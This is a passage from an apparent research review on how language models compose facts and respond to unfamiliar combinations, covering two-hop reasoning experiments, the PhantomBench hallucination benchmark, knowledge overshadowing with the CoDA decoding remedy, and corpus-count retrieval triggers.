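Karmim and colleagues excluded whole people from combined text, so their result doesn't tell us which of the two facts causes the trouble. Zhang and colleagues, whose looped model came up earlier, excluded individual facts instead. Their training data has 2,000 entities (represented by arbitrary symbols) and 40,000 facts, each of which leads from one entity through a relation to another. An eight-layer transformer learned all the facts singly, and also learned 273,600 two-hop chains built from 95% of them. The other 5% never occurred in a chain. That gives four kinds of test question:

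| First fact used in training chains | Second fact used in training chains | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | about 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | over 80% | 97% |
| Yes | No | near 0% | 97% |
| No | No | near 0% | 84% |

The ordinary transformer learned, late in training, to use a first fact that it had only seen alone, but it never learned to do the same with a second fact. This is roughly what coverage would predict. Two first facts that lead to the same entity already give the same answer when each is asked about on its own, so one can replace the other in a chain. A second fact that no chain has used has no such substitute in training.

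To explain the failure, Zhang and colleagues followed the computation through the layers. Suppose the input is a book, the relation "author" and the relation "birthplace". The model processes it in two stages:

1. In the lower layers, up to the fifth, the model combines the book with "author". By layer 5 its activations at the word "author" represent the bridge entity, the writer.
2. In layers 6 to 8, at the word "birthplace", the model fetches this representation and has to find the writer's birthplace from it.

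When the model learns the single fact about the writer's birthplace, however, the writer's name is in the input, so the lower layers can look up the birthplace and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output word. The model therefore stores the fact in the lower layers, where a chain can't use it, because the computation has already passed those layers by the time the model identifies the writer. The upper layers learn to look up a second fact only if the training data includes chains that require it.

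Several experiments support this account. Zhang and colleagues replaced the bridge representation in a chain with one taken from a different fact about the same entity, and the model gave the right answer more often as training went on. The first stage therefore produces a representation of the entity that doesn't depend on how the model reached it. They also blocked attention from the upper layers to earlier words, which hardly affected single facts but reduced accuracy on chains to almost zero. In the most direct test, they gave only the upper layers extra training on the excluded facts, presented as internal representations. Accuracy on the failing chains rose substantially, although the extra training contained no new chains.

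Some pretrained models make errors as if their computation stopped after the first stage. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters on 20 two-hop questions. The models recalled nearly all the single facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the two-hop questions correctly. Their typical error was to give the bridge, or intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

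A looped transformer avoids this mismatch. On the second pass through its layers, the bridge representation goes through the same weights that learned the single facts, so the model can look up the second fact as if the writer's name had been in the input. The gains were smaller with a Llama-style design (54% when neither fact had occurred in a chain) and on facts from the public database Wikidata (62% to 66%). In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues give lower figures for the main looped model, 80% when only the first fact was unused and 60% when both were.

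Looping alone isn't always enough. Zhang and colleagues trained on about seven chains per fact, while Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used two or four. Zhang and Chen's plain looped model answered almost no questions about entities that had never served as a bridge. They then designed a model that passes the bridge to the second loop in the same form as an input word. When they trained it to predict only the answers, two of its three versions answered nearly all of these questions correctly.

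But ordinary language models learn to predict every word, and with that training the success didn't last. The best version reached an average peak of 78% over six runs, then fell to 49%, with individual runs ending between 14% and 86%. By the end it still recalled every fact and usually found the right bridge, but it had lost the second step. Zhang and Chen traced the decline to that step but didn't find the cause. A model can therefore get worse at combining facts while still knowing them, and testing it on single facts wouldn't reveal the change.

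### Counting only facts that a model reliably knows

In finished models, a failed two-hop question may also mean that the model didn't really know one of the facts. A single correct answer can be luck, or depend on the wording of the question. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, deal with this through what they call a double gate. A question counts only if the model gives the right answer to every underlying fact across several paraphrases, and also answers each sub-question correctly on its own. If $G_d$ is the set of questions with $d$ facts that pass both gates, and $E_d$ the ones among them that the model gets wrong, the failure rate is

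$$R(d)=\frac{|E_d|}{|G_d|}.$$

This is the compositionality gap with a stricter test for which cases count in the denominator. The stricter test removed 15% to 44% of the cases that checking the sub-questions alone would have kept.

The benchmark contains 390 questions about the order of historical events. With two facts, the model only has to say which of two events came first, and the events are always more than 50 years apart. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters knew the facts about equally well, but they had learned to answer questions in different ways:

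| Model | Main further training | Stable facts | Failure with two facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning on checked answers | 88% | 0 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Human feedback | 90% | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| DeepHermes 3 | Imitation of written reasoning | 88% | 9 of 19 (47%) |

With samples this small, the difference between the first two models could easily be due to chance. The difference between the first and third is much less likely to be, and 47% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. But the models also differ in their original training data and design, so the table isn't enough to show that the further training method caused the difference.

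The true failure rates are probably lower. Another language model graded the answers, and in a check against a human judge, it accepted only 56% of the answers the human considered right. It accepted only 24% of such answers from Qwen2.5. The check deliberately included many disputed cases, so these figures overstate how often the grader rejects correct answers, but grading errors do seem to affect some models more than others.

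To test the effect of training within one model, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning on questions that combined two or four facts. Its failure rate on four-fact questions fell from 70% to 25%, while its knowledge of single facts hardly changed. Part of this gain may be memorization, because the paper describes no separate training set and the number of training questions, 120, equals the number of benchmark questions at those two lengths. The longer questions, which the training didn't include, are a better test of whether the model learned something general. The training carried over somewhat to six-fact questions, where failure fell from 79% to 60%, but very little to eight-fact questions, where it fell from 81% to 74%.

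### What written reasoning recovers

Many of these failures disappear when the model can write out its steps. Yu and colleagues' standard prompt already allowed up to four sentences of reasoning. When they turned on Qwen3's longer reasoning mode, the model corrected 23 of its 32 failures on questions with four or more facts. Its failure rate then stayed between 19% and 29% regardless of the number of facts, instead of rising from 57% with four facts to 92% with eight. But the benefit depended on the task. With longer reasoning, the model failed on only 4% of questions that asked it to sort events by date, but on 53% of those that asked which events came after a given one.

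Newer, larger models still depend on written reasoning for such questions. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) uses questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died (he was 86, so the answer is radon). When models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and the older GPT-4 got 10%. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 without reasoning, but it answered over 95% correctly with reasoning and knew 99.7% of the single facts. Part of the difficulty seems to be that models do too little computation before answering. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts that counted from 1 to 300 after the question, and they drop to 46% and 17% without this filler.

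Seeing the facts in the prompt can help as much as reasoning. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (*ImplicitHop*, 2026) turned off reasoning in three large open models and asked them questions that chain facts from Wikidata. They kept only chains whose individual facts the model knew. The models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, they correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop ones.

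Smaller models may lack even this ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, answered the single-fact version almost perfectly. None reliably beat guessing on the two-hop version, which has three possible answers. Yu and colleagues also report an 89% failure rate when they put invented facts in the prompt, but their figures for that test conflict. On one task, Qwen2.5 reportedly answered 32 of 33 questions correctly, yet failed 11 of the 12 that passed the check on single facts.

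Reasoning helps for the same reason that looping does. Once the model has written "Tesla died at 86", the bridge is in its input. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training on written-out steps brought accuracy to nearly 100% on chains where neither fact had been used in combination. The gain is sometimes smaller. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared reasoning models with ordinary models of the same generation. The compositionality gap fell from 49% to 18% for OpenAI's models, but only from 41% to 31% for DeepSeek's.

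A model that can't combine two facts in one pass may therefore be able to do so after a few sentences of reasoning. Whether it should abstain depends on how much it can reason before it answers. If Opus 4.5 declined every question it couldn't answer immediately, most of its refusals on the Tesla-style questions would be unnecessary once it could reason. A model's confidence before reasoning may also be a poor predictor of its accuracy afterwards. Models still need to abstain sometimes, because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, and some combinations fail even with reasoning.

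### Failure without a record of doubt

The training experiments measured how often models failed on new combinations, but not whether the models detected that the combinations were new. Karmim and colleagues report only the share of exactly correct answers, even in their appendices. Zhang and colleagues read word probabilities from the intermediate layers to locate the two hops, but they don't report output confidence, entropy (how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers) or abstention for the chains that failed. Zhang and Chen also report accuracy. A model that gets 1% of birthdays right might spread its probability over hundreds of dates, or it might put almost all of it on a wrong one. Its accuracy would be the same in both cases, but its confidence could serve as a reason to abstain only in the first.

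Yu and colleagues do report some abstentions, for 122 questions whose single facts Qwen2.5 reliably knew. They tried three prompts. One asked for brief reasoning before the answer, one asked for an answer alone between fixed tags, and one was plain text without a required format. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share right among answers given |
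|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief reasoning, then answer | 32 | 86 | 4 | 27% |
| Answer only, in tags | 24 | 67 | 31 | 26% |
| Plain text | 19 | 47 | 56 | 29% |

The model abstained fourteen times as often with the plain prompt as with the first one, though the questions and the facts it knew were the same. Its remaining answers were hardly more accurate, whereas they should have been much more accurate if it had mainly declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The first prompt isn't quite comparable, because it asked for reasoning, which also changes what the model can answer. The other two prompts didn't ask for reasoning, and between them the 25 additional abstentions replaced 5 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Declining 25 of the answered questions at random would have removed about 7 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so the model was barely more selective than chance. The plain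 prompt also made answers harder to extract and grade, which adds some noise to the comparison.

In a separate review of 251 failures on shorter questions, Yu and colleagues classified 27 as abstentions, 154 as wrong answers and 70 as formatting or grading problems. One model replied that it had insufficient evidence when asked which came first, the discovery of penicillin or the end of the First World War, although it knew both dates. We can't tell how many of the 27 abstentions were needless refusals, because the researchers didn't press for an answer. We also can't treat any of them as detection of novelty, because some of the comparisons may not have been new to the models and the study has no matching group of familiar combinations.

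Controlled training data would allow a cleaner test, but the dataset matters. In Karmim and colleagues' data, a model could separate new combinations from familiar ones just by recognizing which people had appeared in combined sentences. Zhang and colleagues' data is better suited because the same entity can have some facts that occur in chains and others that don't. On this data, an ordinary transformer usually answers correctly when only the first fact is new to chains, and almost never when only the second is. Uncertainty would therefore be a useful reason to abstain if it rose only when the second fact was new to chains. If it rose equally in both cases, it would only signal novelty.

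## How finished models respond to unfamiliar combinations

Developers rarely publish the text their models learned from, so outsiders can't keep chosen combinations out of a finished model's training data. Instead, they can invent combinations and check that none of them appears in a very large collection of text. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) did this for 62,411 terms and names and tested 23 models on them. Since none of the items exists, any reply that explains one or gives it a date or a place is a hallucination. This makes grading simple, but abstaining is the right response to every question in the benchmark, so a model that declined every new combination would get a perfect score.

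### Making up terms and names

The benchmark contains 36,901 made-up terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 made-up names of things like festivals, elections, battles and books. To make a term, a program took a real term of up to four words and replaced half of it with words from other terms in the same source. Some of the replacements are real words, as in "hemophilia lymphoma". Others are blends of the start of one word and the end of another. For example, the program combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then used it to turn "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To make a name, the program attached a rarer word to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner".

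The program then searched for each candidate in Dolma, a public corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens from 3.4 billion documents, and kept only those with no exact match in any of four capitalizations. The corpus contained 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates (28%), so recombining familiar words often produces a phrase that somebody has already used. Jung and Gonen also removed some of the names that shared a pattern.

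A phrase missing from Dolma may still exist. When the researchers had a model search the web for 2,260 of the items, it flagged 4.6% as real, and excluding them hardly changed the results. Such a phrase may also have been in a model's training data, since only one of the models tested, OLMo-7B, was trained on Dolma.

Each item appears in four basic questions: whether it exists, what it means, when it began or took place, and where. The last three presuppose that it exists. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled each reply as an abstention or not. The broad definition of abstention includes replies that express doubt, point out a problem with the question or ask for context. On a sample of 120 replies, the model's labels agreed with those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators' labels agreed with one another.

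### Models explain things whose existence they would deny

Jung and Gonen ran six small open models on the whole benchmark. These are their hallucination rates, averaged over 17 categories of item:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 14% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 11% | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 14% | 9% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 25% | 13% | 21% |
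| Mistral 7B | 23% | 51% | 24% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46% | 87% | 77% | 84% |
| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |

Gemma 3 has a large effect on the averages. Without it, they would be about 10% for existence questions and 23% for meaning questions. But every model did worse on the meaning questions, although the items were the same. Models can therefore often tell that something doesn't exist when asked directly, yet explain it when the question assumes it exists. In those cases, the model has some information that should lead it to abstain, but its answer doesn't reflect that information.

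Larger and newer models didn't reliably do better. Jung and Gonen tested them on a subset of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names:

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: meaning | Names: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 8% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4% | 14% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 9% | 67% | 67% |
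| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 31% |

Qwen 3 improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, but its 32-billion version was worse. The two reasoning models did very well on questions about existence and badly on all the others. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS, whose error rate on the meaning of terms fell from 55% to 41% at the medium setting. But at that setting, the model hit its length limit before finishing its replies to a fifth of those questions and three-quarters of the "where" questions about terms, and Jung and Gonen scored only finished replies. If the unfinished replies were mainly to the hardest questions, part of the improvement came from leaving those questions out.

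Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash are both from 2026, and the later model did worse on seven of the eight measures. Both belong to Google's faster and cheaper line, so the study doesn't show how the strongest current models behave. It also leaves out web search, which chatbots now often use before they answer. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps with these items, probably because the searches find nothing.

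Specialist training had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, MedGemma hallucinated in 47% of its replies, compared with 90% for the general model it came from. On invented legal terms, the specialist SaulLM hallucinated in 90% of its replies, compared with 64% for a general model from the same family.

An abstention can still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found false or invented statements in 11. For example, Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that there was no well-known "Delta Air train crash", but then described a train derailment in Atlanta that had supposedly grounded one of the airline's planes.

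### Caution about real things

A model can have a low hallucination rate because it detects that an item is made up, or because it declines many questions of every kind. To tell these apart, Jung and Gonen asked the same questions about real terms and names that occur at least 500 times in Dolma. Many of the models abstained selectively, far more often on invented items than on real ones. But Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which had the lowest hallucination rates of the six models, also abstained more than most on real items, so some of their apparent skill at detecting invented items comes from declining more questions of every kind.

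Some of these abstentions on real items were reasonable. Many replies accepted that the term was real but said the question didn't apply to it, which can be correct, for example when the question asks where an abstract concept is located.

### Familiar words and invented words

Only some of the items test compositional novelty. In "hemophilia lymphoma", both words are familiar and only their combination is new. "Entermolecule chemistry" contains a word that no model has learned as a unit, so it tests topic unfamiliarity as well. The names all consist of whole words, but the terms include both types, and Jung and Gonen don't report results for each type separately.

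The closest available comparison is between two of the medical sources. The listed examples from one, a set of disease names, are phrases like "hemophilia lymphoma" and "myelopathy carcinomas", while those from the other are single invented words, such as "Clutterine" and "Convulorrhea". When asked what the items meant, the six core models hallucinated on an average of 47% of the disease names and 22% of the invented words. When asked whether the items existed, they hallucinated on 22% and 10%. All six models hallucinated more often on the disease names for both questions.

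We would expect this if an unknown word is a stronger warning than an unknown combination of known words. But the sources also differ in other ways. Many items in the second source resemble drug names, and the disease items are longer. When a phrase ends in "lymphoma", the model can still describe lymphoma in general. Some of the disease phrases may also contain blended words, because the program could use both kinds of replacement. A proper test would put a real word and an invented one in the same position in the same term.

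An appendix examines which features of an item make hallucination more likely. Jung and Gonen put four questions about each item to seven open models, which gave 28 replies per item, and correlated the number of hallucinations with several measures:

| Feature of the item | Rank correlation with hallucination |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the real term or name it came from | 0.21 |
| Probability of the phrase according to a language model | 0.19 |
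| Greatest surprise at the boundary between two words | −0.20 |
| Similarity in meaning between its words (first measure) | 0.11 |
| Similarity in meaning between its words (second measure) | −0.03 |

Models accept an item more often when it looks more like something real. Surprise at word boundaries is the feature closest to detecting a new combination, because it measures how unexpected a word is after the one before it. Models hallucinated less when this surprise was high, but invented words are also unexpected, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of arranging familiar words in a new way. All of the correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in rank, so a detector that relied on any one of these features would predict hallucination poorly.

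### Do models treat new things as they treat rare ones?

Jung and Gonen suggest that non-existent items can stand in for rare real ones, for which researchers often have no reliable answers. They compared abstention rates in 64 settings (eight models, four questions, and either terms or names). Abstention on non-existent items correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare real items, which occur at most 15 times in Dolma, but at only 0.31 with abstention on common items.

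The types of abstention were also similar for non-existent and rare items. The researchers sorted abstentions into five types, such as admitting ignorance or suggesting that the user had made a typing error. For a typical model, 9% of the abstentions on non-existent items would have to change type to match the distribution for rare items, compared with 43% to match the distribution for common items.

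Models might abstain on "hemophilia lymphoma" because they detect that the combination is new, or because they associate little with the phrase, as they would with an obscure but real disease. The second explanation directly accounts for why models respond similarly to new combinations and rare items, since they would associate little with either. The first could also account for this, because a phrase that occurs 15 times among trillions of words may leave too little trace for a model to distinguish it from one that never occurs.

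The correlation is across pairs of model and question, not individual items. It indicates that pairs with many abstentions on invented items also tend to have many on rare ones, but it doesn't show what triggers the abstentions. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would need phrases whose words are equally common but whose combinations range from absent to frequent. The phrases would also need to have answers, so that abstaining on any of them would be a mistake.

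### New phrases that do have a meaning

Some new phrases are easy to understand. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) studied 798 adjective-noun pairs, 180 of which don't occur in C4, a large public web corpus. They used C4 as a substitute for the models' training data, which the developers hadn't published. For each pair, they asked whether the thing described is still an example of the noun, with five possible answers from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". A yellow flower is a flower, and a counterfeit dollar isn't a dollar, but a counterfeit watch is still a watch. People often agree on the answer even when they have never met the phrase before.

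In the first experiment, short stories provided the context needed to judge whether, for example, a fake crowd is still a crowd. It arguably is if it consists of paid actors, but not if it consists of painted figures. Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral performed about as well as people, and all but one of the models were as accurate on new pairs as on frequent ones. The exception, Llama 2 70B, chose "unsure" more often for new pairs, which was scored as an error. This might be a sign that it detected the novelty, but the experiment included only six new pairs.

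The second experiment used all 798 pairs without stories. Because people disagree about many of them, Ross and colleagues counted a model's answer as acceptable if it fell within one standard deviation of the average human rating. The best models reached about 95%, but this shows little because the test was so generous. A rule that always answered "definitely yes" for adjectives like "useful" and "unsure" for adjectives like "fake" did better than every model except Llama 3 70B.

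A stricter comparison used the probability that Llama 3 70B gave to each of the five answers. The model's distribution was reasonably close to the human one for 75% of the pairs. The fit did not detectably differ between frequent and new pairs. The model did worse when people disagreed and when the right inference was unusual for the adjective.

"Homemade cat" is an example of an unusual inference. Homemade things normally are what their name suggests, as with homemade bread. But a homemade cat is presumably a toy or a model, and people's ratings were spread evenly from "definitely not" to "probably yes". Llama 3 70B put almost all its probability on "definitely yes", so there was no overlap with the human ratings at all. When the researchers had it write 12 stories about a homemade cat before judging each one, it wrote about knitted and cardboard cats, and its ratings came much closer to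 the human ones. It could work out what the phrase probably meant, but its immediate answer didn't use that ability. (Over all pairs, though, writing stories made the fit worse, at 61%.)

Abstaining on the 180 new pairs would have withheld many good answers and would not have prevented the errors on frequent pairs that call for an unusual inference.

In *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a related difficulty, which is that combining concepts can create properties that neither has alone and cancel ones that they do have. An apple on a toothpick is unstable, though neither apples nor toothpicks are known for that, and a rotten apple is no longer crisp. They collected 12,315 pairs of a phrase and a property, and labelled each property as emergent, cancelled or inherited from one of the parts. In a corpus of digitized books, the words in their phrases occurred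 together on average about half as often as chance would predict, compared with 55 times as often as chance for the common two-word concepts in a public database. The calculation leaves out phrases that never occurred, so most of this evidence is about unusual combinations and not strictly new ones.

GPT-4o correctly judged whether a phrase had a given property in 83% of cases, but identified the type of property in only 56%, compared with 81% for people. It classified 29% of cancelled properties as ones the phrase still had, which is like saying that a rotten apple is crisp. When asked to name an emergent property, models tended to give one that already belonged to a part of the phrase, such as "delicious" for an apple on a toothpick. On a score from 0 to 100 for how much more strongly a property belongs to the whole phrase than to its parts, OpenAI's o1 reached 44 and people 49. On the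 corresponding score for cancelled properties, o1 did better than people, scoring 68 to their 59.

The models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores aren't reliable estimates for current models. The type of error may be more informative than its frequency. Models answered based on what one part of a combination usually implies, and they rarely expressed doubt. Llama 3 70B never chose "unsure" when it rated its own stories. Song and colleagues didn't give their models an option to abstain, so they measured failure on unusual combinations but not whether the models recognized the combinations as unusual.

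### Answering a more common question

A model that calls a rotten apple crisp has in effect answered a question about apples. Some of the hallucinations in PhantomBench are similar. For example, a model asked about "deathinducing excitation" may explain the death-inducing signaling complex, which is real, without mentioning that it has changed the subject. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed a general account of such errors. When a prompt contains two conditions, $A$ and $B$, and the model neglects $B$, its probabilities for the answer $y$ satisfy

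$$p(y\mid A,B)\approx p(y\mid A).$$

They call this knowledge overshadowing. When they asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. In the model's training corpus, mentions of male AI scientists outnumbered mentions of female ones by 431 to 0, though this count presumably missed women described in other words. The best system in Keysers and colleagues' tests made the same kind of mistake when it ignored "female".

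If overshadowing is nearly complete, the two sides of the formula are almost equal. Both are distributions over answers, so the model is about as confident in answering the full question as it would be with $B$ left out. A model that confidently names famous AI scientists would then be about as confident when it names the wrong ones for a narrower question. However unusual the combination, checking the model's confidence wouldn't reveal the error or show that it should abstain.

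### How popularity and length affect the error

To study the cause, Zhang and colleagues trained models on facts they had made up. In one task, several events have the answer "Dubai" to the question of where they happened, and a less popular event has the answer "Istanbul". Overshadowing occurs when the model answers "Dubai" for the Istanbul event too. Because a model might not have learned the popular answer properly in the first place, they divide the rate of this error by the rate at which the model gives "Dubai" when it should:

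$$R=\frac{p(\text{popular answer}\mid\text{rare question})}{p(\text{popular answer}\mid\text{popular question})}.$$

For Llama 2 7B, the relative rate rose with the imbalance in the training data:

| Task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When an event happened | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Where it happened | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Gender of a person | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
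| Questions with "not" | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned this pattern into a formula. Let $m$ be the number of training examples of the popular kind and $n$ the number of the rare kind, so that the relative popularity is $P=m/n$. The relative length $L$ compares the whole prompt with the part that makes the rare question different:

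$$L=\frac{\text{length of shared words}+\text{length of distinguishing words}}{\text{length of distinguishing words}}.$$

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" distinguishes the question from more common ones about North Korea. The other six words are shared, so $L$ is 7. With $S$ for the number of parameters in the model, the law is

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c},\qquad R(S)=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c},$$

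where each formula holds when the other two quantities stay fixed. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ determine how steeply the error rises, and $P_c$, $L_c$ and $S_c$ are the values at which it would start from zero. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the imbalance adds the same number of percentage points to the error rate.

The earlier results for Llama 2 give a rough check of the logarithmic law. For questions about where an event happened, a logarithmic line through the rates at 10:1 and 100:1 predicts 60.4% at 25:1 and 67.4% at 50:1, close to the measured 59.4% and 67.8%. For questions about when it happened, the line predicts 55.6% and 63.0%, which is four or five points too high. The law can't hold indefinitely, because a model can't give the popular answer more than 100% of the time. On random sequences of tokens, Llama 2 had already reached 100% at an imbalance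 of 100:1.

The main experiments used such random sequences so that a model's prior training could not influence the result. The researchers varied $P$ from 2 to 100, $L$ from 1 to 100 and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. They then used the fitted law to predict how often models would make the error after fine-tuning on ordinary English sentences. The predictions were off by 8% of the true rate on average, or about 4 percentage points for a true rate of 50%.

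The finding about size is perhaps the most surprising, because larger models usually make fewer factual errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and therefore absorb rare patterns into popular ones. The largest Qwen and Llama models in PhantomBench also did worse than smaller ones in the same family, but the benchmark doesn't control for differences in training. The overshadowing experiments used only models from 2023 or earlier, all much smaller than today's leading models.

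Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, in which the model learns the popular pattern so well that it applies the pattern to cases where it doesn't belong. They derive an upper limit on the model's error on the popular examples and show that this limit falls as $m$ and $L$ grow. Because the limit applies only to the popular examples, it is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove that generalizing well on those examples causes errors on the rare ones.

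The main limitation of these experiments for studying compositional novelty is that the rare combinations were in the training data. The models were trained on the Istanbul example and still gave the popular answer, so the law describes failure on rare combinations. If a combination never occurred, $n$ is zero, $P$ is undefined and the formula makes no prediction. A model that neglects a combination that appeared once in training will probably also neglect one that never appeared, but the experiments don't test this.

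The evidence from more capable models consists of individual examples. When researchers asked GPT-4o for the chance that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box would be alive when someone opened it, it correctly answered 0%. When they described the box at greater length but kept the word "dead", it answered 50%, which is the answer to the familiar version of the puzzle. This fits the prediction about length, but one example can't establish how often it happens.

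### Giving the neglected word more weight

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy that requires no further training. It's called CoDA, short for "contrastive decoding to amplify overshadowed knowledge", and compares what the model would say with and without each word of the prompt:

1. Hide one word of the prompt $X$ to get a shortened prompt $X'$, and compute the model's probabilities for the next word of its answer under both.
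2. If the probabilities hardly change, treat the hidden word as overshadowed. If they change a lot, the model was already using it, so try another word.
3. Once an overshadowed word turns up, score each plausible next word $y$ by how much the full prompt favours it over the shortened one, and choose the word with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(y)=\log p(y\mid X)-\log p(y\mid X').$$

Suppose a user asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning. A model might give Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, a probability of 30% and an African researcher 10%. Without the word "African" in the question, those probabilities might be 40% and 2%. Ordinary decoding would choose Bengio, who has the higher probability when the word is included. CoDA would choose the African researcher, because including the word makes that answer five times as likely and makes Bengio less likely. To avoid choosing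 absurd words whose probability happens to rise by a large factor, CoDA considers only words that are at least 1% as likely as the most likely word.

The researchers tested it on three datasets. MemoTrap includes requests to end a well-known proverb with an unusual word. NQ-Swap supplies a passage in which a false name has replaced the correct answer to a question, and the model has to answer according to the passage. The third is their own overshadowing data. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

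| Test | Llama 2 7B | with CoDA | Mistral 7B | with CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| MemoTrap, history of science | 33.4 | 38.9 | 36.7 | 43.7 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Overshadowing, event times | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Overshadowing, random sequences | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

The paper's headline gains of 13.1, 18.3 and 27.9 points are the largest on each dataset. Some of the others are much smaller, but CoDA beat ordinary decoding in every test on these datasets. Asking the models to reason step by step helped on MemoTrap and NQ-Swap but slightly lowered accuracy on event times. CoDA made little difference to Llama 2 on general benchmarks. The model's score fell from 42.7% to 41.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and rose from 22.1% to 24.3% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search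 engine.

MemoTrap and NQ-Swap mostly test whether a model follows its prompt when the prompt conflicts with what it memorized in training, so they offer only indirect evidence about new combinations of facts. CoDA also can't supply facts the model hasn't learned. If the model has never learned of an African researcher in the field, giving more weight to "African" may just produce a different wrong name.

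The comparison in the second step may be more useful for abstention than the new answer, because it can flag a possible error before the model replies. The researchers used it to predict hallucinations and report an accuracy of 18% to 53%, depending on the test. When they asked the models whether they were confident in the answer they were about to give, the accuracy was between 0% and 5%. But a word can also make no difference because it's irrelevant. Hiding "sunny" in a question about the capital of sunny Spain should leave the answer unchanged, and a system that abstained whenever a word had no effect would wrongly decline to answer. The accuracy figures don't measure how often the comparison flags questions that the model answers correctly, which one would need to know before using it to decide when to abstain.

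## Detectors that compare a query with training data

Jung and Gonen searched a corpus to check that the phrases they invented for PhantomBench did not occur in it. A program can run the same kind of search while a model is answering, as *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does. The system counts how often names occur in the training text, alone and together, and fetches passages from Wikipedia when the counts are low.

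### Counting names and pairs of names

The counts come from an index of the 4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo-2, an open model. A local copy of the index takes up about 28 terabytes, but it returns a count in milliseconds. The system uses it at two points:

1. Before the model answers, a program picks out the set of names $\mathcal{E}_Q$ in the question (people, films, places and so on) and averages their frequencies in the corpus $\mathcal{P}$. The system retrieves passages about the question if

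$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_Q|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_Q}\mathrm{freq}(e;\mathcal{P}) < 1000.$$

2. The model then writes its answer, one fact per sentence. After each sentence, a small language model extracts every claim as a triplet $(h,r,t)$, which consists of two names, $h$ and $t$, and the relation $r$ between them. The system counts the windows of 1,000 tokens, $\omega$, that contain both names:

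$$\mathrm{cooc}(h,t;\mathcal{P})=\big|\{\omega\in\mathcal{P} : h\in\omega \ \text{and}\ t\in\omega\}\big|.$$

If this count is below 1 for any claim in the sentence, the system searches Wikipedia for $h$ and $r$, and the model rewrites the sentence.

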